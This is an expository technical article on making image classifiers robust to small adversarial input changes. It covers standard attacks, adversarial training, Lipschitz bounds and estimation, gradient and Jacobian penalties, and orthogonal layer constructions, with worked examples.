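# Making neural network classifiers less sensitive to small input changes: Lipschitz regularisation, random self-ensembles and noise injection

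## Small input changes and how robustness to them is measured

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to give the same answer when someone changes its input slightly. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "lorry". A standard network can be very accurate on ordinary photographs, but almost any picture it classifies correctly can be changed, in ways a person wouldn't notice, so that the network gets it wrong. This matters for security because someone might use such changes to get past a malware filter or a face recogniser. It also matters when nobody intends harm, because an answer that depends on details people can't see is hard to rely on.

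Besides training a network on attacks, engineers can use three kinds of method to make it less sensitive to small input changes. Lipschitz regularisation and Lipschitz-bounded layers limit how fast the network's output can change as the input changes. Noise injection adds random numbers to the input, or to values inside the network, during training. Random self-ensembles and randomised smoothing also add noise at prediction time. They run the network several times on the same picture and average the outputs or take a majority vote.

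### From an image to a score

A digital image is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, making 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. ImageNet, the standard large collection, has 1,000 classes and much bigger images. Inception v3, a common ImageNet network, takes inputs of 299 by 299 pixels, or about 268,000 numbers. Training on CIFAR-10 takes far less computation, so most of the evidence comes from it, but a method that works there may still fail on ImageNet.

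A classifier is a function that takes an image x and returns one score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so it is negative when the prediction is wrong. If a picture of a cat scores 7.1 for "cat", 5.0 for "dog" and less for everything else, its margin is 2.1.

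Training uses a single number, the loss, to measure how bad an answer is. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the network's weights shows how to adjust the weights so that the loss falls. Most attacks start from the gradient with respect to the input, which shows how quickly the loss rises as each of the 3,072 input numbers rises. The same calculation gives this gradient, with the weights held fixed.

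### Adversarial examples, noise and blur

The systematic study of harmful input changes began as a security question. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked classifiers that separate malicious PDF files from harmless ones. They followed the gradient of the classifier's score downhill, adding keywords to a malicious file until the classifier labelled it harmless. Adding five to ten keywords fooled a linear classifier almost every time. Neural networks at first seemed much harder to fool, but only because their score was nearly flat far from the point where the label changes, so the gradient gave the search no direction. When the researchers added a term that pulled the file towards typical harmless files, the search succeeded far more often. This was an early case of what is now called gradient masking,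 in which a classifier appears robust because its gradients mislead the attack, even though harmful perturbations still exist.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the same fragility in image networks and coined the term "adversarial example". They could build one for every image they tried. On AlexNet, an ImageNet network, the average change over 64 images was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

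*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses only a linear score, a weighted sum of n inputs, to explain why such small changes matter. If the weights have average size m and an attacker moves every input by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by ε·m·n. This total grows with the number of inputs, so it can be large even when each change is invisible.

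Random noise mostly cancels out instead of adding up. If every input moves up or down by ε at random, the average effect on the score is zero, and for weights of similar size the typical effect is about ε·m·√n. With 3,072 inputs, the deliberate change moves the score about 55 times as far as a typical random one. In experiments by Szegedy and colleagues on handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 made a small network misclassify every digit, while Gaussian noise of the same size left its error at roughly 2%, barely above its error on clean digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to people, but the network still classified about half of them correctly.

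Common corruptions such as blur, fog or heavy compression differ from adversarial perturbations in that they are usually visible, often alter the picture far more, and arise independently of any particular network. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) observes that adversarial perturbations take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance. Good results on blurred photographs are therefore weak evidence of how a network will perform under attack.

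### How large is a small change?

A perturbation δ is a change added to an input, and a norm measures its size. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²). The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. An ℓ∞ limit lets every value in an image change by the full amount at once, whereas an ℓ2 limit applies to all the changes combined, so an attacker can make larger changes to a few pixels or smaller changes to all of them. Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that neither norm matches human perception exactly.

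*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes 8/255 as the standard ℓ∞ limit on CIFAR-10. Work on Lipschitz-bounded networks, such as *LipNeXt* (2026), instead reports guarantees at ℓ2 lengths of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 figures are not comparable, despite their shared denominator. For a CIFAR-10 image, √3,072 is about 55.4, which gives the following sizes.

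| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | Largest change to one value (ℓ∞) | Length (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 radius of 36/255, spread evenly | 0.0025 | 0.14 |
| Every value moved by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.25 | about 0.9 | about 13.9 |

A change of length 36/255, spread evenly over the image, moves each value by less than one brightness step. The corner of the 8/255 box is twelve times further away, so a guarantee at the smaller radius leaves most of the box uncovered. The noise is about a hundred times as long as the certified radius, but a network can tolerate it much more easily than its length suggests because the noise has no preferred direction. Length also grows with image size, so the same noise on a 299-by-299 colour image has a length of about 130.

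### Attacks

A threat model sets out what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's architecture, its weights and the full details of the defence. For random networks, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, assume that the attacker knows the distribution of the noise but not the particular draw, and average gradients over many draws (expectation over transformation, or EOT). In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the network's architecture or weights. One option is to build adversarial inputs against a substitute network, because these often fool the target network too. Szegedy and colleagues built adversarial digits against one network, enlarged the changes somewhat, and found that the altered digits fooled a network trained on separate images 43% of the time.

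The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y)).

Here L is the loss, y is the correct class and ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input. Each input value moves by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. This is exactly the worst ℓ∞ perturbation for a linear two-class model, and a quick approximation to it for a deep network.

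Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and, after each one, moves the result back into the allowed set if it has left it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient-based searches will not find much higher losses, although it cannot exclude an isolated point where the loss is higher.

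The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation δ that produces a chosen wrong answer. It minimises the size of δ plus c times the amount by which the target class's score falls below that of the highest-scoring class, and it tries different values of c. Defensive distillation had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner designed their attack against this defence, and it succeeded on every image.

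These methods are still commonly used. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports all three at 8/255, along with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, also uses AutoAttack for its scores.

### Adversarial training, the baseline

Adversarial training is the defence against which researchers compare all others. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two nested parts, where θ stands for the network's weights:

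minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), with the maximum over all allowed δ.

Each training step runs an attack on the current network, then updates the weights so that the network classifies the perturbed images correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained a digit network on FGSM examples and cut its error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that, at larger perturbation sizes, networks trained this way become resistant to FGSM but not to PGD. They therefore trained with PGD, which took seven attack steps for every update on CIFAR-10.

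Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Under white-box attacks at 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% for FGSM and 45.8% for 20-step PGD. Accuracy was 64.2% on seven-step PGD examples from a separately trained copy and 86.0% on those from an ordinarily trained network, so a weak attack can make the same network look almost twice as robust.

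Those figures are now out of date. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed RobustBench in July 2026 and lists a best CIFAR-10 model with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on clean images. Adversarial training still gives no guarantee of robustness. The attack inside the training loop only approximates the worst case, so a low training loss does not prove that no harmful perturbation exists.

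### The Lipschitz constant

A proof needs some limit on how fast the scores can change. The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. It is the largest factor by which f can stretch the distance between two inputs, and its value depends on the norms in use. For a smooth function of one variable it is simply the steepest slope. The sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4. Its global Lipschitz constant is therefore 0.25. Between x = 4 and x = 6 the slope never exceeds about 0.018, and that is the local Lipschitz constant on this interval, some fourteen times smaller. Loose values are common even for simple functions: Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, point out that earlier work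 had put the sigmoid's constant at 1. A bound that uses 1 is still valid, but four times too pessimistic.

A classifier's Lipschitz constant describes its scores, because the predicted label jumps from one class to another and so has no Lipschitz constant. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet can stretch a difference between two inputs. The bounds ranged from 2.75 to 11, and they multiply because each layer feeds the next. The researchers noted that small enough bounds rule out adversarial examples, but that large bounds do not show such examples exist.

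A margin is a poor measure of robustness without such a bound. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. A standard network has a margin of 10.2, which falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. The other network is 1-Lipschitz, so its output never changes by more than its input does. Its margin is only about 0.34, but no perturbation shorter than 0.24 can change its prediction. This distance, called the certified radius, is the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant and a fixed factor.

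### Three measures of accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a named attack of a stated size. Certified robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the answer. The definition requires both conditions because a network's answer can be provably stable but wrong.

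The quantity that everyone would like to know is the share of images that no allowed perturbation can spoil. Exact calculation is out of reach for networks of useful size, so researchers approach it from both sides. For the same network, test images, norm and perturbation size,

certified robust accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy under an attack.

The right-hand figure is too high if the attack misses a harmful perturbation, and the left-hand figure is too low if the proof method is too crude to confirm that a safe image is safe. With randomised smoothing, the left-hand figure also has a small, stated probability of being wrong.

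A stronger attack can sharply lower the upper figure without any change to the network. Athalye and colleagues re-examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Better attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, and four fell to 0% accuracy. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, also among the nine, kept 47%. A certified figure cannot fall in this way as long as the proof and the software behind it are sound, but it usually covers much smaller changes. One Lipschitz-bounded CIFAR-10 network in the *LipNeXt* comparison, AOL Large, has a clean accuracy of 71.6% and a certified accuracy of 64.0% at 36/255 (about 0.14), falling to 49.0% at 108/255. The 64.0% is not directly comparable with the 75.28% in Bunzel's survey, because it is a lower bound for perturbations of length up to 0.14, whereas the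 survey's figure is an upper bound for lengths up to 1.74.

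## Measuring sensitivity and penalising it during training

A network's Lipschitz constant limits how far its scores can move for a given change in the input. Engineers can't read it directly from the weights, so they compute an upper bound, or a lower bound from the steepest change they can find. They can also add such measures to the training loss as a penalty, which makes the network less sensitive but slightly worsens its fit to the data.

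### The product bound

Suppose one layer stretches the distance between two inputs by a factor of at most 3, and the next layer stretches whatever it receives by at most 2. Together they cannot stretch it by more than 6. The same reasoning covers any number of layers and gives

Lip(f) ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖,

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix. This is the matrix's largest singular value, the most by which it can stretch any input. The activation functions between the layers add nothing to the product as long as their slope never exceeds 1. That is true of the most common one, ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

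The bound is exact only if the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. For example, the matrix diag(2, 0.5) doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and diag(0.5, 2) does the opposite. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the bound for applying one after the other is 4. But together they return every input unchanged, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1.

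This mismatch gets worse with depth. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) analysed an idealised case in which each matrix has one dominant direction and these directions are random. Each activation layer then makes the product too large by a factor of at least π, so a network with five linear layers and four activation layers between them has a combined factor of at least π⁴, or nearly 100. They also trained small ReLU networks, with 20 neurons per layer, on a problem with two inputs, few enough for a grid search to find the steepest point almost exactly. Their refinement, SeqLip, examines neighbouring layers in pairs.

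| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip bound | Steepest point found by grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 73 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

For AlexNet, the product bound was about 36 million. A prediction with a margin of 10 would then have a certified radius of roughly 0.0000002, which is too small to be useful. SeqLip lowered the bound to about 5.5 million, but nobody knows how far that is from the true Lipschitz constant.

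Calculating the constant exactly is impractical. A ReLU network is linear in any region where the same neurons stay active, so its Lipschitz constant is the most it stretches distances in any of these regions. With n neurons, there may be as many as 2ⁿ patterns of active neurons to check. Scaman and Virmaux proved that the problem is NP-hard even for a network with two linear layers, so no algorithm can solve every case efficiently unless P = NP.

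### Power iteration

The product bound still needs the spectral norm of each layer. A full singular value decomposition is slow, so the usual method is power iteration, which needs only multiplications:

1. Pick a random vector v and scale it to length 1.
2. Compute u = Wv.
3. Compute Wᵀu and scale it to length 1. This is the new v.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until ‖Wv‖ stops changing. This length is the estimate of the spectral norm.

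Each round multiplies the part of v along each singular direction by the square of the corresponding singular value, so the direction with the largest singular value soon dominates. For diag(2, 0.5), starting from equal parts of both directions, successive estimates are 1.46, 1.996 and 1.99999. Convergence takes longer when the two largest singular values are close together. The estimate approaches the true value from below, because the matrix cannot stretch a vector of length 1 by more than its spectral norm, so a guarantee based on the estimate can be slightly too generous.

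A convolutional layer applies the same small filter all over the image, but its full matrix W is enormous. Scaman and Virmaux avoided writing it out by noticing that WᵀWv is the gradient of ½‖Wv‖² with respect to v, which standard deep learning software can compute directly from the layer.

### Tighter bounds from semidefinite programming

The product bound treats each layer separately. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP, which analyses several layers together. It uses semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices in which a solver can reliably find the global optimum.

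When a neuron's input changes by a, its output changes by some amount b. If the slope of the activation function always lies between 0 and 1, then b(a − b) ≥ 0. LipSDP gives each such inequality a non-negative weight and looks for the smallest number ρ for which the weighted inequalities together imply

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² ≤ ρ ‖x − x′‖².

The Lipschitz bound is then √ρ. The LipSDP-Neuron variant chooses a separate weight for every neuron. LipSDP-Layer uses one weight per layer, which makes it faster but its bound looser. For a ReLU layer between diag(2, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 2), the product bound is 4, the LipSDP-Layer bound is 2.125 and the LipSDP-Neuron bound is 1, which is exact.

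Fazlyab and colleagues ran LipSDP-Neuron on a nine-core computer. It took 5 seconds for a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons and 735 seconds for one with 3,000, so six times as many neurons took about 140 times as long. They handled 50,000 neurons in about 12 minutes, but only by splitting a 500-layer network into five-layer blocks and multiplying their bounds, which brings back some of the looseness. By comparison, a single convolutional layer with 64 channels at full CIFAR-10 resolution has 65,536 neurons.

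Making the network less sensitive requires changing its training, not just estimating its Lipschitz constant more accurately. Brau and colleagues point out that certificates may stay small even with an accurate constant, because ordinary training does not push the decision boundary away from the images.

### Penalising large singular values

The most direct approach is to penalise the factors in the product bound. Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, minimised

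loss + (λ/2) · (‖W₁‖² + … + ‖W_K‖²),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a matrix with largest singular value σ, the penalty adds λσuvᵀ to the gradient, where u and v are the corresponding output and input directions of length 1. In diag(2, 0.5), this shrinks the 2 and leaves the 0.5 alone. Weight decay, the standard penalty on the sum of all squared weights, shrinks both, so it also weakens directions that were not making the network sensitive and may carry useful information.

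The extra computation is small. Yoshida and Miyato ran one round of power iteration per training step, starting from the vector v left over from the previous step, and this was enough for a good approximation. They set λ to 0.01 after a grid search.

They tested whether the penalty improved accuracy on new images, not whether it stopped attacks. They trained four combinations of network and dataset, each with batches of 64 and of 4,096 images. The penalty gave the highest test accuracy in six of the eight cases, and weight decay did in the other two. The gains were clearest with large batches, where a VGG network on CIFAR-10 reached 88.5% with the penalty, 86.3% with weight decay and 85.8% with neither.

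For convolutional layers, Yoshida and Miyato arranged the filter weights in a matrix with one row per output channel and penalised the norm of that matrix. The layer's Lipschitz constant can be larger than this norm, because neighbouring filter positions overlap and each input value is used several times. In *Parseval Networks*, Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) showed that for a one-dimensional filter of width 2k + 1, the constant can be up to √(2k + 1) times the norm. The same argument gives a factor of up to 3 for a 3-by-3 filter.

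### Parseval networks

Cisse and colleagues wanted every singular value to be close to 1, so that a layer would neither amplify differences nor lose information. Their penalty for each weight matrix is

(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where I is the identity matrix and the norm sums the squares of all entries. After each ordinary training step, they made one further update to reduce it:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

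(A full gradient step would have 2β instead of β, which only rescales the setting.) The update keeps the singular directions unchanged and changes each singular value s to (1 + β)s − βs³. With β = 0.5, a singular value of 0.5 moves to 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Values slightly above 1 move down towards 1.

Cisse and colleagues used a much smaller β, 0.0003 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 0.0001 on a dataset of house numbers, choosing the values by accuracy on held-out images. At 0.0003, a singular value takes about 6,800 updates to rise from 0.5 to 0.98, or 17 passes through the CIFAR-10 training images, if the ordinary training steps do not interfere. For large fully connected layers, they saved time by updating a random 30% of the rows at each step. The singular values of the trained matrices were clustered tightly around 1.

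Residual networks need another change, because they add a layer's input to its output. If both branches have a Lipschitz constant of 1, their sum can have a constant of 2. Parseval networks therefore replace the sum with a weighted average, using learned weights that always add up to 1.

Cisse and colleagues attacked 28-layer residual networks with FGSM. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the Parseval network was slightly more accurate than the standard one, at 96.3% against 95.6%. When the perturbation's Euclidean norm was 1% of the image's, the Parseval network's accuracy was 81.8%, against 76.6% for the standard network. At about 2.2%, the gap narrowed to 69.1% against 67.2%, while a standard network trained on FGSM examples had 84.9% accuracy. These figures probably overstate the networks' robustness, because the researchers did not report results for a multi-step attack such as PGD.

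### Penalising the gradient of the loss

Penalties on weights treat all inputs alike. Another family of penalties measures how steep the network is at the training images themselves. For a small perturbation δ, the loss changes by about δ · ∇ₓL. If no input value may move by more than ε, the largest possible increase is ε‖∇ₓL‖₁, where the ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute values of all the entries. If δ may have an ℓ2 length of up to ε, the largest increase is ε‖∇ₓL‖₂. This suggests training on

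L(x, y) + ε‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖,

with the norm that matches the perturbations of interest.

Drucker and LeCun introduced a penalty on the squared gradient in the early 1990s to improve accuracy on new data. They named the method double backpropagation because the software computes the gradient with respect to the input, then differentiates the result with respect to the weights. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2018), among others, later used the idea as a defence against adversarial examples.

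Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, showed that one-step adversarial training amounts to the same penalty when ε is small. The strength of the penalty therefore has a natural starting value, the size of the perturbation that the network should withstand. They also avoided the second round of backpropagation by measuring how much the loss rises over a tiny step of length h in the attack direction d:

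‖∇ₓL(x)‖ ≈ (L(x + hd) − L(x)) / h, with h = 0.001.

Finlay and colleagues used the same gradient to compare how vulnerable images are to attack. If ℓ₀ is the lowest loss at which an image is misclassified, then (ℓ₀ − L(x)) / ‖∇ₓL(x)‖ estimates how far an attacker must move an image x to get it misclassified. The estimate takes little computation, but it assumes the loss keeps rising at the same rate as at x.

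### Penalising the Jacobian

The Jacobian J of a classifier is the table of all its slopes, with one row per class and one column per input value. The entry J_ci shows how quickly the score for class c rises as input value i rises. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, penalised the sum of its squared entries, averaged over each batch of training images:

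loss + (λ/2) · average of ‖J(x)‖²_F, where ‖J‖²_F = Σ J_ci².

For a linear classifier, penalising ‖J‖²_F is ordinary weight decay. For a deep network, computing ‖J‖²_F exactly takes one backward pass per class, or 10 on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet. Hoffman and colleagues instead estimated it using a random direction v of length 1 in the space of scores. They computed the number v · f(x) and its gradient with respect to the image. With C classes, C times the squared length of that gradient equals ‖J‖²_F on average, because each squared entry of v averages 1/C.

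The estimate for one image is noisy, but the errors largely cancel out over a batch. With batches of 100, a single random direction gave almost the same accuracy and the same Jacobian norm as the exact calculation. Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and at most about twice as long in the other cases measured. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) had already reported that a random projection did not reduce accuracy in a smaller digit experiment. It also found that penalising the slopes of the scores worked slightly better than penalising those of the softmax probabilities.

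For MNIST, Hoffman and colleagues chose λ = 0.01 based on clean accuracy and accuracy under random noise. The Jacobian penalty reduced the average Jacobian norm from 32.9 to 1.1, while test accuracy stayed at about 99%. Weight decay reduced the norm only to 4.6, and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, to 21.5. They then tested the networks against random noise, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack. The network with the Jacobian penalty was more robust in every test than those with weight decay, dropout or no penalty, and combining the penalty with FGSM training increased robustness further. However, MNIST is an easy dataset, and many defences that work on it fail on photographs.

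### Gradient penalties on ImageNet

For several years, gradient penalties looked much weaker than adversarial training on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, overturned this view with one of the simplest versions. They took a Swin Transformer, a modern image network, that others had already trained on ImageNet, and trained it for a further 100 passes through the data on

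0.8 · L + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ₓL‖₁,

with ε = 4/255. The constant σ = 0.225 accounts for the rescaling of pixel values before they enter the network. The comparison network had the same starting point but was trained adversarially, with three PGD steps per update. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at three ℓ∞ limits and the time per training batch.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
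|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% | 2.94 |

Training with the penalty achieved about 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at 4/255 in 63% of the computing time, without training on perturbed images. It still took two and a half times as long as ordinary training and lowered clean accuracy by more than six points. The gap to adversarial training widened as perturbations grew, as expected, because the penalty is based on the slope at a single point. AutoAttack includes an attack that does not use gradients, so misleading gradients alone are unlikely to explain the result.

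Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the improvement over earlier work mainly to the activation function. The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so the input gradient of a ReLU network changes abruptly from one region to the next. The derivative of the penalty does not capture these jumps. GELU and SiLU have a similar shape to ReLU but are smooth, and the Swin Transformer uses GELU.

To isolate the effect of the activation function, the researchers took a ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, and made copies with every ReLU replaced by GELU or SiLU. The swap destroyed the network's accuracy, so they retrained all versions for three passes over the training data before applying the gradient penalty or adversarial training. With ReLU, the penalty made clean accuracy fall sharply and hardly improved robustness. With GELU and the same settings, it produced clean and robust accuracies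 very close to those from adversarial training. Anyone who wants to use a gradient penalty should therefore check the activation function first.

### Why a penalty gives no guarantee

Gradient and Jacobian penalties act only at the training images, and a network can be steeper elsewhere. When Yoshida and Miyato trained a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, the loss gradient shrank at the training images but grew at the test images. Finlay and colleagues warn that the largest gradient over the training data can grossly underestimate the Lipschitz constant. In a ten-layer convolutional network on MNIST, Scaman and Virmaux found that the steepest slope at any data point was 38, while a search over other inputs found a slope of 108.

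Penalties on weight matrices affect the function everywhere, but they only discourage large norms. If 20 layers each end up with a spectral norm of 1.5, the product bound on the network's Lipschitz constant is still about 3,300. Spectral normalisation and orthogonal layers avoid this by building the limit into each layer.

A small gradient at an input does not prove that the function is insensitive to small changes around that input. The function tanh(100(x − 0.05)) has a slope of only about 0.02 at x = 0. The tangent line at that point crosses zero at about x = 55, but the function changes sign at x = 0.05, where its slope is 100.

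The softmax function can produce the same effect in a classifier. The gradient of the loss depends on the slopes of the scores multiplied by the errors in the predicted probabilities, so it almost vanishes when the network is very confident. Multiplying every score by ten makes the scores ten times as steep without changing any prediction, but in a two-class network with a margin of 2.1, it shrinks the loss gradient by a factor of about 14 million. Training can therefore reduce a penalty on the loss gradient partly by making the network more confident, without moving the decision boundary. A penalty on the Jacobian of the scores discourages this scaling, because steeper scores increase the penalty.

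A network can have a small loss gradient at an image and still misclassify it after a small perturbation. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 with ten-step PGD, which failed on only 0.25% of 10,000 ImageNet images. The ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient averaged 0.03 on the images where the attack failed and about 3,000 where it succeeded. AutoAttack still reduced the network's accuracy to zero, so small perturbations also caused errors on the images with almost no gradient.

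## Building a network with a known Lipschitz constant

A layer can be designed so that it never increases the distance between two inputs, whatever weights training produces, which a penalty cannot guarantee. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and this bound doesn't need to be estimated after training.

Setting the constant to 1 is a convention. Multiplying every score of a 1-Lipschitz network by K gives a network with a constant of at most K, but the margin grows by the same factor, so the predicted class and the certified radius stay the same.

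Biases do not affect distances, and ReLU is already 1-Lipschitz, so most of the work is in constraining the weight matrices. Some standard components must also be left out, such as batch normalisation, which divides by a standard deviation and can stretch distances a great deal when that deviation is small. Prach, Brau and colleagues left it out of all their networks in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024).

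### Spectral normalisation

The simplest method divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm:

W = θ / ‖θ‖,

where θ is the matrix that training adjusts. Miyato and colleagues introduced this in 2018 for generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial images and another learns to tell them from real ones. They estimated ‖θ‖ by power iteration, so the result can slightly exceed the limit of 1.

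Spectral normalisation controls only the largest singular value of a weight matrix. It turns diag(2, 0.5) into diag(1, 0.25), which preserves the first coordinate of an input but shrinks the second to a quarter. In a network with 20 such layers and random rotations between them, the difference between two inputs typically shrinks to about 0.01% of its original length. The network is still 1-Lipschitz, but its margins shrink too, and so do its certified radii. Gradients shrink in the same way during backpropagation, which makes the early layers hard to train.

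An orthogonal layer avoids this. Its matrix satisfies WᵀW = I, so

‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = xᵀx = ‖x‖².

Because every singular value is 1, the weight matrices do not shrink the signal in any direction, however many layers the network has. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proves that if a network whose weight matrices have spectral norms of at most 1 has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, one can replace each weight matrix with one whose singular values all equal 1 without changing the function.

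They also compared the two approaches by training three-layer networks to give real images higher scores than artificial ones. For 1-Lipschitz networks, the gap between the average scores cannot exceed the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of images, so a larger gap means that the network makes fuller use of the Lipschitz constant it is allowed. On CIFAR-10, networks with the same activation function reached a gap of 1.62 with spectral normalisation and 2.08 with orthogonal matrices.

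### Formulas that produce orthogonal matrices

An ordinary gradient step would leave an orthogonal weight matrix W no longer orthogonal. Most methods therefore train an unrestricted matrix θ and compute W from it with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix. The gradient passes through the formula to θ. After training, the engineer can compute W once and store it.

One formula is already familiar from Parseval networks. Björck and Bowie's method from 1971 repeats

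A ← A(I + ½(I − AᵀA)),

which is the Parseval update with β = 0.5. Cisse and colleagues took only one tiny step per update, whereas Anil and colleagues ran two or three full steps every time the network processed a batch, and 15 or more at the end of training.

The **Cayley transform**, which Trockman and Kolter applied to convolutional networks in 2021, needs no repetition. It starts from A = θ − θᵀ, a skew-symmetric matrix, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. Then

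W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

is orthogonal. For a 2×2 example, take A with rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0):

1. I − A has rows (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1).
2. I + A has rows (1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1). Its determinant is 1.25, so its inverse has rows (0.8, −0.4) and (0.4, 0.8).
3. The product W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6).

Each column has length √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, and the columns are at right angles because 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. W rotates the plane by about 53 degrees. Any other value in place of 0.5 would give a rotation by a different angle.

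The **matrix exponential** of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal too:

W = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

Singla and Feizi used the matrix exponential in 2021 for skew orthogonal convolution (SOC). Software has to cut off its infinite series, so the result is only approximately orthogonal. For a 2×2 skew-symmetric matrix A with spectral norm 1, stopping after the A² term gives a matrix that lengthens every vector by 12%, while stopping after the A⁴ term gives one that shortens every vector by 0.6%. According to Prach and colleagues, SOC scales A to a spectral norm of 1, then uses 5 terms in training and 12 at prediction time.

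The **block reflector** is the most recent of these formulas. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, start from a matrix V with fewer columns than rows and compute

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

The matrix P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects any vector onto the space that the columns of V span. Projecting twice is the same as projecting once, so P² = P, and W = I − 2P satisfies W² = I − 4P + 4P = I. Since W is also symmetric, it is orthogonal. With the single column V = (1, 2), VᵀV is 5 and W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). This W reflects vectors across the line through (2, −1), which is perpendicular to V, so it sends (1, 2) to (−1, −2) and leaves (2, −1) unchanged.

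If V were square and invertible, W would always be −I and training could not change it. Lai and colleagues therefore gave V only an eighth to a half as many columns as rows, which also makes the formula quicker to compute. A single block reflector (BRO) layer can't produce every orthogonal matrix, including the rotation from the Cayley example. But two reflections in succession make a rotation, and in experiments deep networks of BRO layers were about as accurate as those using other orthogonal layers.

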